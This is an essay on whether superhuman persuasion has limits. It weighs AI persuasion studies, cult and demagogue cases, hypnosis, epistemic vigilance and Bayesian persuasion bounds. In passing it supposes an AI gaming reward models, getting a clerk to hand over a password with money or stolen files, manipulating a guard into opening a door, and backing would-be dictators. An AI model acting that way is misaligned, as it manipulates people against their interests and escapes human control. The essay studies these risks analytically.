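# Are There Ceilings on Superhuman Persuasion and Aesthetic Influence?

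## What a ceiling on persuasion, humor or art would mean

Persuasion is an attempt to use a message to change what another person believes, favors or does. Comedy and art also aim for a response, such as laughter, pleasure or the feeling of being moved. Only other people's responses show whether any of them has worked. The limits of these abilities became a practical question with large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that these systems now shift opinions in text chats more than elite debaters do.

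A ceiling is an upper limit on the response that an ability can produce in people. If persuasion has a low ceiling, an AI far more capable than today's would be little more persuasive than a good human advocate. "Superhuman" means better than the best humans at the same task under the same conditions, so an ability can be superhuman even if its ceiling is not far above the human record.

### Abilities that only a response can measure

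The rules of chess determine who wins, whatever an audience thinks, and a program can apply them millions of times a day. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Game rules and proof checkers are just as reliable when grading moves or proofs that no human would have found, so progress need not slow down at the human level.

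A joke can't be checked for correctness the way math or code can. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, attributes large gains in math and code to checkable rewards. For other kinds of work, it lists three obstacles: there is no ground truth, human annotation is expensive, and reward models can be gamed. A reward model is trained to predict how well people will respond to an output. The system in training often finds outputs that the reward model rates higher than people do, and a classic example is output that scores well just because it is long. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports the same difficulty in designing rewards for storytelling, which has no correct answer.

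The grader may also know less than the writer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes rewards learned from human preferences as "bounded by the raters that produce them." If ordinary annotators cannot recognize expert prose, their choices cannot be used to identify it, let alone anything better. The paper also found that off-the-shelf AI judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose, so training on their judgments would teach a model to write worse. A model trained with such a grader would stop improving because of the grader's limits, though readers might still have been capable of a much stronger response.

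This problem seems more serious for literature than for persuasion. Many people think a novel can be better than its first readers notice, but a speech is only as persuasive as its effect on listeners, and it can move people who could never write a great speech themselves. Persuasion is hard to measure mainly because it takes so much of people's time. The median policy conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted 14 minutes, so a thousand of them would take more than 230 hours, and each would yield one noisy measurement.

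There are ways around slow feedback, with mixed results so far. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies that appeared between January 2022 and October 2025, describes a debt-collection system whose reward model was trained on actual repayments and produced scores that agreed well with expert ratings. It also describes a study in which tests on simulated users predicted that personalized chatbots would improve people's environmental habits, but real users showed no significant change. Persuasion could also improve indirectly, since a model that gets better at reasoning in general may well argue better too. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asks how far gains in automatically graded areas will spill over into other tasks. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to expect slower progress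 in persuasion, but it isn't evidence that listeners have a limit.

### Five kinds of ceiling

People who argue about "the ceiling" on persuasion often have different limits in mind, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

The scale ceiling comes from the measuring instrument. Someone who starts at 80 on a 0–100 agreement scale can move up by only 20 points, however good the argument is. This may have affected Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Their AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, and they suggest that people who already agreed had less room to change. A longer scale or a harder question would remove the limit without making anyone more persuadable.

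The listener ceiling is the most that any message could move a given person on a given matter. Five minutes of talk may be enough to convince an adult of a surprising fact about arithmetic, but it is hard to imagine five minutes that would get the same adult to kill a grandparent. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues summarize, a chatbot weakened people's belief that eating meat is necessary or natural but not their belief that it is nice or normal. Perhaps tastes are harder to change by argument than justifications are, or perhaps a better message would have worked. No experiment measures a listener ceiling directly, since the strongest effect on record shows only that the ceiling is at least that high.

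If a skill had a ceiling, the best practitioners would do only slightly better than average ones. If an average fundraiser gets 10 strangers in 100 to give and the best in the country gets 13, talent seems to make little difference, and an AI's extra talent might not help much either. In chess, by contrast, a grandmaster beats an ordinary club player nearly every time. Inferring AI's limits from human performance is shaky, though, because all human fundraisers share certain limits, such as how fast they can recall facts and type.

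The medium can also impose a ceiling, because only so much fits into 500 words or ten minutes. A superb chess program that starts with half its pieces missing can lose to a mediocre player, and a superb advocate limited to one text message may be similarly handicapped. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, its lead over coached debaters disappeared.

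Reach is how many people hear the message. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots persuade about as well per person as video ads, but reach fewer people because of what it costs to get voters to talk to them. In a town of 100,000 people, a conversation that shifted 1,000 of them by 12 points would move the town's average by 0.12 points, while an advertisement that shifted 50,000 of them by one point would move it by 0.5 points.

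The first four limits apply to each person, and the tightest one determines the outcome. If the medium allows a shift of at most 8 points, a listener who could in principle move by 30 will move by no more than 8, however skilled the persuader is. The total effect is the shift per person multiplied by the number of people reached. The same limits apply to a comedian, who may face a review form that stops at five stars, a listener who dislikes jokes, rivals who are nearly as funny, a three-minute slot, or an empty room.

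### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomized experiment. Researchers ask participants how far they agree with a stance, randomly assign them either to a persuader or to a control group that nobody tries to persuade, and then ask the same question again. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement each time by averaging three items rated from 0 to 100. Their control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so both groups spent time typing to a partner and differed only in whether the partner tried to persuade them.

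Suppose agreement rises from 45% to 57% among people who heard the message, and from 45% to 47% in the control group. The effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 percentage points (pp). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so the researchers can attribute those 10 points to the message.

Leaving out the control group can mislead badly. In a propaganda experiment in the survey by Noels and colleagues, 47% of people who read a human-written article agreed with its thesis, but so did about 24% of people who had read nothing. (Those figures count the share of people who agree, which is a different quantity from an average shift along a scale. Reports sometimes use "percentage points" for both.)

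Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread:

effect in SD = (average in the persuaded group − average in the control group) ÷ SD of the answers

If answers on the 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a 10-pp effect is 0.4 SD. A shift of 0.6 on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.4 SD. However, the same shift in points looks larger when converted to SDs in a group of like-minded people, because their answers have a smaller SD.

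An average also doesn't show who moved. An average effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone shifted by ten points, or that a tenth of people went from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move. The listener ceilings in these two cases are very different.

Persuasion can also be measured by what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to Save the Children. This is stronger evidence than a stated intention, although a pound is a small stake and limits the size of the effect the study could measure. Many other studies use proxies, such as how convincing a text seems, which of two arguments looks stronger, or whether readers trust the source. Noels and colleagues warn that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own view. In the marketing, health and politics experiments they review, messages fitted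 to personality had smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on how persuasive people found them. Claims about ceilings based on such ratings apply to how highly people rate arguments, which may level off at a different point from how much their beliefs change.

### How researchers measure aesthetic response

A poem isn't usually meant to move readers toward a position. There is also no obvious equivalent of a control group, because a reader who hasn't seen a poem has nothing to rate. Aesthetic measures therefore mostly compare works with one another.

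The simplest measure is a rating, where people score a story or a picture from, say, 1 to 5. Ratings are easy to collect and average, but good works crowd together at the top of the scale, and two people who like a work equally may give it different scores.

Pairwise choices avoid some of this by asking only which of two works a person prefers. A common model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each work a hidden strength and turns the difference into a probability:

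chance that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two strengths. A difference of 2 gives A an 88% win rate, a difference of 4 gives 98%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. The win rate flattens out against 100% while the strengths keep drifting apart. A comparison with weak rivals can therefore produce what looks like a limit on quality and is only a scale ceiling. A result near 50% is ambiguous as well: people may not care, or half of them may love A and the other half B.

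Measures of what people choose or pay for are closer to ordinary life. Researchers can record which of several advertisements someone clicks, or how much a listener would pay for a concert ticket. Payment has no fixed maximum except the buyer's budget. But it also depends on fame, price and advertising, so a book may become a best-seller more because it reached many people than because it affected its readers unusually strongly.

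### Better than any human, or able to make anyone do anything

Some people use "superhuman persuasion" to mean persuading better than any human can. Others take it to mean the power to make anyone do anything, and dismiss the idea as magic. Distinguishing five levels of persuasive power helps separate these meanings.

1. Subhuman. The persuader succeeds in favorable settings, such as explaining a well-supported idea, but does worse in general than a friend or a decent salesperson.
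2. Ordinary human. This is the level of a friend who badly wants something, or of the best seller at the local car dealership.
3. Charismatic leader. The persuader matches the most persuasive people in history and can get some listeners to devote their lives to a cause they would not have chosen.
4. Hypnotic. The effects go well beyond any human's but still have bounds. One route gives each person in a large population a leader's attention, fitted to that person. The other gets individuals to do things they would never normally do, by means that onlookers cannot explain.
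5. Arbitrary control. Some sequence of words or sounds makes the hearer carry out any action the body can perform.

An AI can be superhuman at one narrow task without ranking high on this ladder. Beating human debaters at changing policy views is a real superhuman result, but shifting agreement by several points is far from inspiring lifelong devotion. "Anyone, anything" describes only the fifth level. To reach it, a controller would have to work out which state of a particular brain leads to the wanted action, then produce that state through sight and sound alone. Brains may be too chaotic for this or take too much computation to simulate, and conversation may carry too little information in either direction. These objections don't rule out the third level, which a few humans seem to have reached.

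An AI could also matter without reaching the highest levels of persuasion. *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that twentieth-century dictators gained enormous power with human abilities, and that an AI a little better than they were could back several ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The argument assumes that skill contributed much to the dictators' success, which is open to dispute. One commenter also doubts that AI will soon surpass humans at something evolution has optimized so heavily.

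### Where persuasion stops

Bribes, threats and force also change what people do, but they are not persuasion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. A bribe is an offer, so most theorists would not call it coercion, though some make exceptions. Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. The influence of a bribe or threat comes from what the other party can give or inflict, so an offer of a million dollars is equally tempting from a human and from an AI.

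Manipulation is closer to persuasion than coercion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz's view that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons. Experimenters use "persuasion" more broadly, for any message meant to change a view. A lie and a sound argument can both count, and an attitude scale doesn't distinguish between them.

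The line between changing someone's mind and changing their options is disputed in places. Emotional blackmail ("do this or I'll stop being your friend") is commonly called manipulation, but it changes the target's options. Feinberg placed all these forms of influence on one spectrum of force, from outright compulsion to simple requests. Bluffs are also hard to classify. Someone who threatens to publish secrets they don't have depends on being believed, so a ceiling on persuasion would limit them, but it would not limit someone who has the secrets. An AI with money or stolen files could get a clerk to hand over a password without changing the clerk's opinion about doing so.

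## The dispute over charismatic leaders, cults and skill limits

AI systems already change more minds than expert humans in text chats, a result Clark (2026) calls definitive in *Import AI 462*. But those chats were short and dealt with policies and small donations. No ethics board would approve an experiment on whether a persuader can get strangers to abandon their families or start a war. People who argue about how far persuasion could go therefore look to politicians, cult leaders and hypnotists, and often draw opposite conclusions from the same famous cases.

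### The argument that social skills have low ceilings

Some activities leave very little room for skill. Two people who know how to play tic-tac-toe well will always draw, and a supercomputer can do no better against either of them. Chess has far more room for skill, which Elo ratings can measure. As with the hidden strengths in the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two players' ratings determines the stronger player's expected score.

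A skill ceiling can be thought of as the number of steps between a novice and the best possible player. In chess, a step could be a 200-point rating lead, which gives an expected score of 76%, counting a draw as half a win. A casual player might be rated 1,000 and the best programs are rated above 3,500, so about a dozen such steps separate them.

Nobody has built a ladder like this for persuasion, but skeptics expect it would be short. Getting rich takes skill but also a lot of luck. Political forecasting is a closer comparison, because researchers can score forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that most political experts forecast poorly, and even the "superforecasters" who do better have an advantage only over fairly short periods. Skill seems to go furthest in formal systems such as chess and mathematics, which have clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise.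 Social life is noisy, and people also resist when they notice someone is trying to use them.

The skeptics find the same pattern in politics and sales. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which suggests that their personalities suited one place and time. If political genius were like chess genius, we might expect the same person to succeed repeatedly in quite different political systems. Salespeople do get training, but the skeptics say that past a fairly low level of competence, their results depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

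The evidence from politicians is weak, though, because they get so few attempts. A chess master plays thousands of games, whereas Napoleon couldn't start over as an unknown in Brazil to see whether he would rise to power again. Lyndon Johnson may also be a counterexample. Robert Caro's biography describes him coming to dominate one institution after another, from campus politics to the US Senate.

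Noise can also hide skill without limiting it. Suppose one fundraiser succeeds with 50% of the people she talks to and another with 55%. After ten conversations each, nobody could reliably tell which is better, but after 10,000 the second would have about 500 more donors. A small edge would add up for an AI that talks to millions of people. Noise does set a limit when success depends on facts that the persuader can't find out, such as an argument the listener had with her brother that morning. Greater intelligence would still help then, but probably with rapidly diminishing returns.

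### Whether the best cult leaders mark the limit

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that an AI could be better at creating cults than the best human founders. The blogger accepts that an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but is skeptical of a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people who would normally never join a cult. A comment on *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes the argument.

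The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks something stops at the most extreme level observed so far. Socrates might have guessed that it can't get colder than about 40°F, since it rarely gets colder than that in Athens. The actual limit is about −460°F, and physicists needed careful experiments and theory to find it.

Alexander also thinks Hubbard is the wrong record holder, because people stop using the word "cult" for leaders who are successful enough. He puts Hitler one level higher. When Hitler joined the party that became the Nazis, it had 55 members, and he rose from obscurity to dictator in about ten years. Alexander cites stories of people who hated Hitler, went to a speech or two out of curiosity, and pledged their lives to the cause. Above Hitler he puts Muhammad, whom he calls a genius at creating movements, without suggesting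 that he was evil or manipulative. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends, and by his death he ruled Arabia. Alexander thinks the level to worry about is the one above Muhammad.

The temperature analogy is a good reason not to treat Hubbard as a limit, but it doesn't show that the real limit is far away. How far a machine could surpass the most successful cult founders depends on what held them back. The fastest human needs more than nine seconds to run 100 meters because of the limits of the human body, which don't apply to cars. Similarly, a machine might far surpass cult founders if they were limited by their own memory, energy and waking hours, but it might not if they ran out of people willing to give up everything for a stranger. The biographies of cult leaders are compatible with both explanations.

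Alexander's ladder also measures more than persuasion, because the number of people who obey a leader depends on armies and institutions as well as on how many people the leader persuaded. *slightly super persuasion will do*, which predicts that persuasion will be a route to power for AI, concedes that converting adults is very difficult because they already have competing beliefs. It attributes most religious growth to high birth rates, conquest or adoption. The billions of people born into a religion are therefore little evidence of how persuasive its founder was.

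The economist Bryan Caplan gives a much narrower reason for doubt. He is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. He is probably right, but his example combines a medium ceiling of only ten words with one of the hardest things to persuade anyone to do. Ten words can have a large effect when they concern something the listener already cares about. "Your daughter is in the hospital" would get almost any parent to leave a meeting, whether or not it was true.

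trevor1, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, was more optimistic about short messages. He proposed that some combination of 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could find it. One reply pointed out that millions of people are already trying to write short, persuasive posts, so the most influential ones are probably close to the best possible message for a general audience. trevor1 largely conceded the point. Competition on social media favors posts that people share, however, and those aren't always the posts that change readers' minds.

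The same reply put no limit on what a superintelligence could do with 50 to 100 words written for one person. Another commenter thought this might work on some highly suggestible people but wouldn't change most people's deeply held values. An AI has finite time to search through messages, and its model of the reader is bound to be imperfect. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 strings of ten words, so the AI would have to predict which ones were worth sending, and it might get only one try.

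### A persuader built from the best parts

Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think that humans are close to the best possible persuaders. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, he proposes starting with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, whose existence shows that their level is possible, and then adding advantages no human has. This AI would correctly read every signal the listener gives. It would have a vast store of knowledge and unlimited time to think, and it would never make a stupid or emotional tactical decision.

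The AI would also rehearse conversations using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that helped computers master the board game Go. A program considers several possible moves, plays out many continuations of each, spends more effort on those that are going well, and picks the move with the best record. In a conversation, the moves would be the AI's replies, and a simulated human would play the opponent. The AI could try a thousand versions of a difficult conversation before having it with the real person.

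Each of these additions seems likely to help, and together they make it hard to believe that human persuaders are at the limit. It is less clear how much they would help. The value of rehearsal depends on how closely the simulated listener matches the real one, and simulations can mislead. The chatbots described earlier improved the environmental habits of simulated users but not of real users. A long search could make this problem worse, since it would tend to find replies that exploit mistakes in the simulation. Mowshowitz reports that his attempts to argue for this ability in person were "highly unpersuasive," and he grants that it is fair to ask how early it would appear compared with other AI abilities.

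A simpler version of the argument doesn't depend on new techniques. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders are extremely effective with some people, even if none is effective with most people. An AI that had mastered all their styles might win over anyone who is susceptible to at least one.

How many people an AI could win over by switching styles depends on how much the groups susceptible to each style overlap. Suppose there are 20 styles and each works on 10% of people. If susceptibility to each style is independent of the others, the share of people who would fall for at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the same 10% fall for every style, the share is still 10%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between. The AI would also have to work out which style to use on each listener, because someone who has seen through one attempt may be on guard against the next.

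Not every style can be copied in text, either. In the comments on *slightly super persuasion will do*, one reader says that the same words have a different effect when they come from a big, scary-looking man, a small child or an AI. Charles Manson controlled his followers partly with drugs and power games, which would be hard for a chatbot to imitate. Another reader answers that AI can already produce images, video and sound, and could get help from a charismatic human.

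### What evolution did to speakers and listeners

People have been persuading one another for as long as they have had language, and those who did it well probably had more allies and more children. Evolution did far less to prepare the human mind for mathematics, so the previously mentioned commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* expects AI to surpass us in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. The commenter isn't sure, because language models already seem to argue rather well.

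The argument is better evidence about when superhuman persuasion might arrive than about whether it has a ceiling. Evolution optimized birds for flight over a very long time, and jets are still much faster, because they can burn kerosene and don't have to reproduce. Human persuaders also evolved under constraints that don't apply to machines, such as a brain that runs on about 20 watts and has to learn everything in one lifetime.

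But evolution also shaped listeners, which is a better reason to expect a limit. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that if speakers could easily mislead listeners, people would do better to stop listening, and human communication would have collapsed. Since it didn't, listeners must have ways to protect themselves. People consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and check whether a claim fits what they already believe. When it doesn't fit, they may still accept it if the speaker has earned enough trust or gives a good enough argument.

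Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's co-authors, applied this idea to history in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, advertising and demagogues mostly fail to change minds, and succeed mainly when they tell people what they were already inclined to believe. A demagogue, he argues, succeeds by finding out which way opinion is already moving. Mercier also thinks that tired or distracted people who can't evaluate a message properly tend to fall back on their existing beliefs and reject it, contrary to the popular idea that they will believe anything.

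Critics doubt that vigilance works as well as this. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined many experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths, and found that they were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, argues from such results that listeners' vigilance can't be what keeps communication reliable, and that the more likely explanation is that speakers are mostly honest. Defenders of vigilance can answer that people in these experiments usually have to judge strangers by their manner, with no chance to check the claim or the speaker's record. In ordinary life, people often catch lies by making those checks.

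This disagreement matters for AI. If people are safe mainly because liars risk their reputations, a system that can talk to each person privately, under any name, might escape that risk. Greater eloquence would be less useful if people are safe because they check claims against what they know. Even then, vigilance would not protect them from a persuader who is competent and trustworthy on many small matters and then misleads them on a large one.

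### Who joined the Unification Church

The sociologist Eileen Barker has some of the best figures on how well an intense attempt at conversion works. She studied the Unification Church, a new religion founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose members were known as Moonies. In the 1970s, many people believed that the church brainwashed recruits, and some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up their beliefs. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), Barker describes how she obtained a list of British members, interviewed a random sample of them, often for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time. Her questionnaires covered 224 members and 217 workshop attendees, according to British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of surveys.

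Barker also tracked over 1,000 people who signed up for the church's live-in workshops in and around London during 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found very similar results in a study of 104 potential converts in the United States. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that 4% of those who attended were full-time members two years later.

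According to Sexton, hosts at the workshops smothered guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church. Deception could carry recruits all the way to membership, since 18% of American members said they hadn't realised which church they were joining until afterwards. But few recruits stayed, and turnover kept the movement small. Barker once said on the radio that there were fewer than 150 members in Britain, and indignant listeners protested that they knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because so many had left. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* finds high attrition reported throughout the research on cults, and says that without it cults would have grown exponentially and taken over the world.

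Whether 4% is low depends on the comparison. Defenders of the idea of mind control consider it remarkably high, because only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's revival meetings came forward to commit themselves to Christianity, and those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the Moonies became full-time missionaries. But everyone at a Moonie workshop had already agreed to spend days with the church. Wikipedia's article *The Making of a Moonie* reports that fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited one of the church's centers were still in the movement two years later.

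Sexton reports that Barker found no strong sign that the 4% were gullible, and that members were neither less educated nor measurably madder than other people. But when asked what their ideal in life had been when they first met the church, they were especially likely to say that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. This suggests that the church had most success with people who were already looking for a cause, although converts may also remember their earlier lives as emptier than they were.

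Technique seems to have mattered too. Observers of the movement thought its camp at Boonville, California, was unusually systematic and effective at recruiting. If so, the London workshops did not reach the limit of what even the same church, with the same beliefs, could achieve.

### What hypnosis adds

People differ widely in how they respond to hypnosis, which might seem to be the clearest case of words overriding a person's will. To measure this, researchers read out a standard script and count how many suggestions each person follows, such as that an arm has become too heavy to lift. Some people follow nearly all of them and others almost none. The trait is also very stable. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989), in *On the Degree of Stability of Measured Hypnotizability Over a 25-Year Period*, retested 50 people 25 years later and found a correlation of 0.71 with their original scores.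 Since everyone hears the same script, and a recording can deliver it, most of the variation must come from the listeners.

Hypnosis also gives less power over people than it seems to. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment*, told deeply hypnotized people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare fingers and throw acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions kept everyone safe. Five of the six hypnotized people did as they were told, but so did all six people who were only pretending to be hypnotized. Participants later said they had trusted the experimenters not to let anyone get hurt.

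The result weakens the case that people have firm limits. Ordinary, unhypnotized people did things that looked extremely dangerous because someone they trusted, in a respectable university, told them to. The experimenters did not need to be especially eloquent. But the participants probably never believed that they were about to injure anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that trust can make people willing to hurt others.

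### Hitler's speeches and Nazi votes

Historians can check at least part of Alexander's account of Hitler. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on Hitler's speeches before five national elections between 1927 and 1933. The Nazis chose where he spoke, so a high Nazi vote in those places might only show that the party had sent him where it was already popular. Selb and Munzert therefore compared the change in the Nazi vote where he spoke with the change in similar places where he didn't.

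According to the University of Konstanz's summary, Hitler's speeches had a "negligible impact" overall on the Nazis' electoral fortunes. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise* describes the one exception, the presidential run-off of 1932, when his speeches raised his vote share by one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies. That campaign lasted only a month, and his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. A Hertie School press release quotes the researchers' view that Hitler's charisma as a speaker mattered less than the political conditions of the time.

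This is strong evidence that his speeches did not win over whole districts, but weaker evidence about their effect on the people in the hall. If 5% of a district's voters attended a rally and one in ten of them switched to the Nazis, the party's share would rise by only half a point, which would be hard to detect. The stories of sudden conversion could therefore be true even if the rallies barely changed the election results. The comparison also can't detect any influence Hitler had on all districts at once, through newspapers or through the party members he inspired to campaign for him.

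*slightly super persuasion will do* gives another reason to doubt that circumstance explains everything. Dictators tend to have had an unusually explicit desire for power, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. If success were pure luck, such ambition should be no more common among dictators than among everyone else. This is reasonable, but it mainly shows that people who want to be dictators are the ones who try. Showing that skill decides which of them succeed would require comparing dictators with the many ambitious people who failed.

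### From some followers to anyone, and from failure to a limit

A leader with 80,000 devoted followers has shown that some people will give up almost everything for a cause. But in a country of 80 million, that is one person in a thousand, and most of them selected themselves by coming to meetings, liking what they heard and staying when others left. "This leader can win over some people" is therefore a very different claim from "for any person, there is a message that would win them over." An AI that wanted a large following might need only the first claim to be true, while an AI that needed a particular security guard to open a door would need something close to the second.

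Choosing which leader to study after seeing who succeeded creates a similar problem. Suppose 1,024 equally talented people set out to found a movement, and each needs ten lucky breaks in a row, with even odds on every one. On average, one of them will get all ten. That person's biography would be full of moments when everything went right, and readers could easily mistake its subject for a genius. Real founders surely differ in talent, but we can't work out by how much from a list of the most successful ones.

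Failures are just as easy to overinterpret. Nine out of ten people at Barker's workshops didn't join, but the workshops tested one set of beliefs, presented over a short time by hosts who used much the same approach with everyone. Someone who thought Moon was ridiculous might have joined a different group a year later, or joined Moon's if a close friend had done so first. A failed attempt shows that one message didn't work on one person at one time, while a limit on persuasion would have to hold for every message anyone could send.

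## How far a rational listener can be moved

Mathematics can set a limit that holds for every possible message, at least for an idealized listener who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Economists call her Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for updating on evidence. Her prior is the probability she gives a claim before hearing anything.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how well the best possible persuader could do against such a listener. The persuader can't pay or threaten her, but he decides what evidence she will see, for example by choosing which tests to run and which witnesses to call. She knows how he chose, and she sees the true results.

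A rational listener's expected belief after seeing the persuader's evidence must equal her belief before seeing it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and is about to check a perfect forecast. She has a 30% chance of becoming certain it will rain and a 70% chance of becoming certain it won't, so her expected estimate is still 30%. If she expected the forecast to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction, so the persuader can produce any mix of beliefs that averages to her original belief.

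### The prosecutor and the judge

In the main example in "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge's prior probability of guilt is 30%. She considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation, but the law makes him report the full outcome.

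Of 100 such defendants, 30 would be guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and convict the guilty 30 if an investigation always revealed the truth.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation, one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60 cases, half of them correctly. In those cases the judge's belief in guilt is exactly 50%, and she convicts all 60. In the other 40 she is certain of innocence. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%, or 30%, as the rule requires. If the investigation pointed to even one more innocent person, her belief in the cases where it points to guilt would fall below 50% and she would convict nobody.

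The judge understands all of this and convicts anyway, because when guilt is 50% likely, a conviction is as likely to be right as an acquittal. She gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. The prosecutor has not harmed her, but he gets all the benefit of the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, limited rationality may be the reason.

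### Prior divided by threshold

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Call the prior p, the belief at which the listener acts t, and the chance that she ends up acting q. When she acts, her belief is at least t, and when she doesn't, it is at least zero. Her average belief is therefore at least q × t. Since that average must equal p, q can't be more than p ÷ t:

highest chance of success = prior ÷ threshold (at most 1)

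The threshold depends on the stakes. Someone who thinks that wrongly acting is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing should act only when she is 99% sure. An official who controls access to a dangerous system might have that threshold and believe that 1% of requests are legitimate. The best possible persuader could then get her to approve at most 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01%, of requests. Out of 9,900 requests, she would approve 100, which are the 99 legitimate ones and one that is not.

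| Prior | Threshold | Success if the evidence reveals the whole truth | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 20% |

Persuaders can have much more influence when people act on slight suspicions. A parent might rush to a hospital over a 5% chance that their child is there, so a persuader could trigger that trip up to 20 times as often as the child is actually there.

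The formula limits how often persuasion succeeds, but not how far a single listener can move. Good evidence can raise the official's confidence from 1% to 99% in one conversation, and an applicant with a legitimate request and the means to prove it can succeed every time. The limit also depends on her prior being accurate. If half of all requests were legitimate, honest evidence alone would get half of them approved. The formula therefore mainly limits how often a persuader can mislead people.

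Intelligence does not appear in the formula, though a cleverer persuader may get closer to the limit. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used language models as both persuaders and listeners in such games, and found that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained substantially more. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) studied a separate obstacle, the computation needed to find a persuasive message. More computing power would help with that but would not raise the limit for a Bayesian listener.

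### Lies, selective evidence and silence

The prosecutor in the example has to report his results honestly. If he could lie, a rational judge who knew this would trust his reports less. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating gives the persuader a larger gain than the honest one they model, so their result is also an upper bound for dishonest persuaders.

The bound fails when the listener is wrong about what the persuader is doing. If the judge thinks the lab reports are genuine but the prosecutor forges one for every defendant, she will convict all 100. She will be right only 30 times, so she would have done far better to ignore him.

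The prosecutor can exceed the limit of 60 convictions without forging evidence if the judge doesn't allow for his motives. Suppose a test implicates every guilty defendant and 5% of innocent ones. He runs 20 independent versions on each defendant and shows the judge one incriminating result, if there is one. About 64% of innocent defendants will fail at least one test, so he can present an incriminating result against 75 of the 100 defendants. If the judge assumes he ran only one test, she will be about 90% sure of guilt in each case and convict all 75. If she knows about the other tests, she will put the chance of guilt at 40% and acquit.

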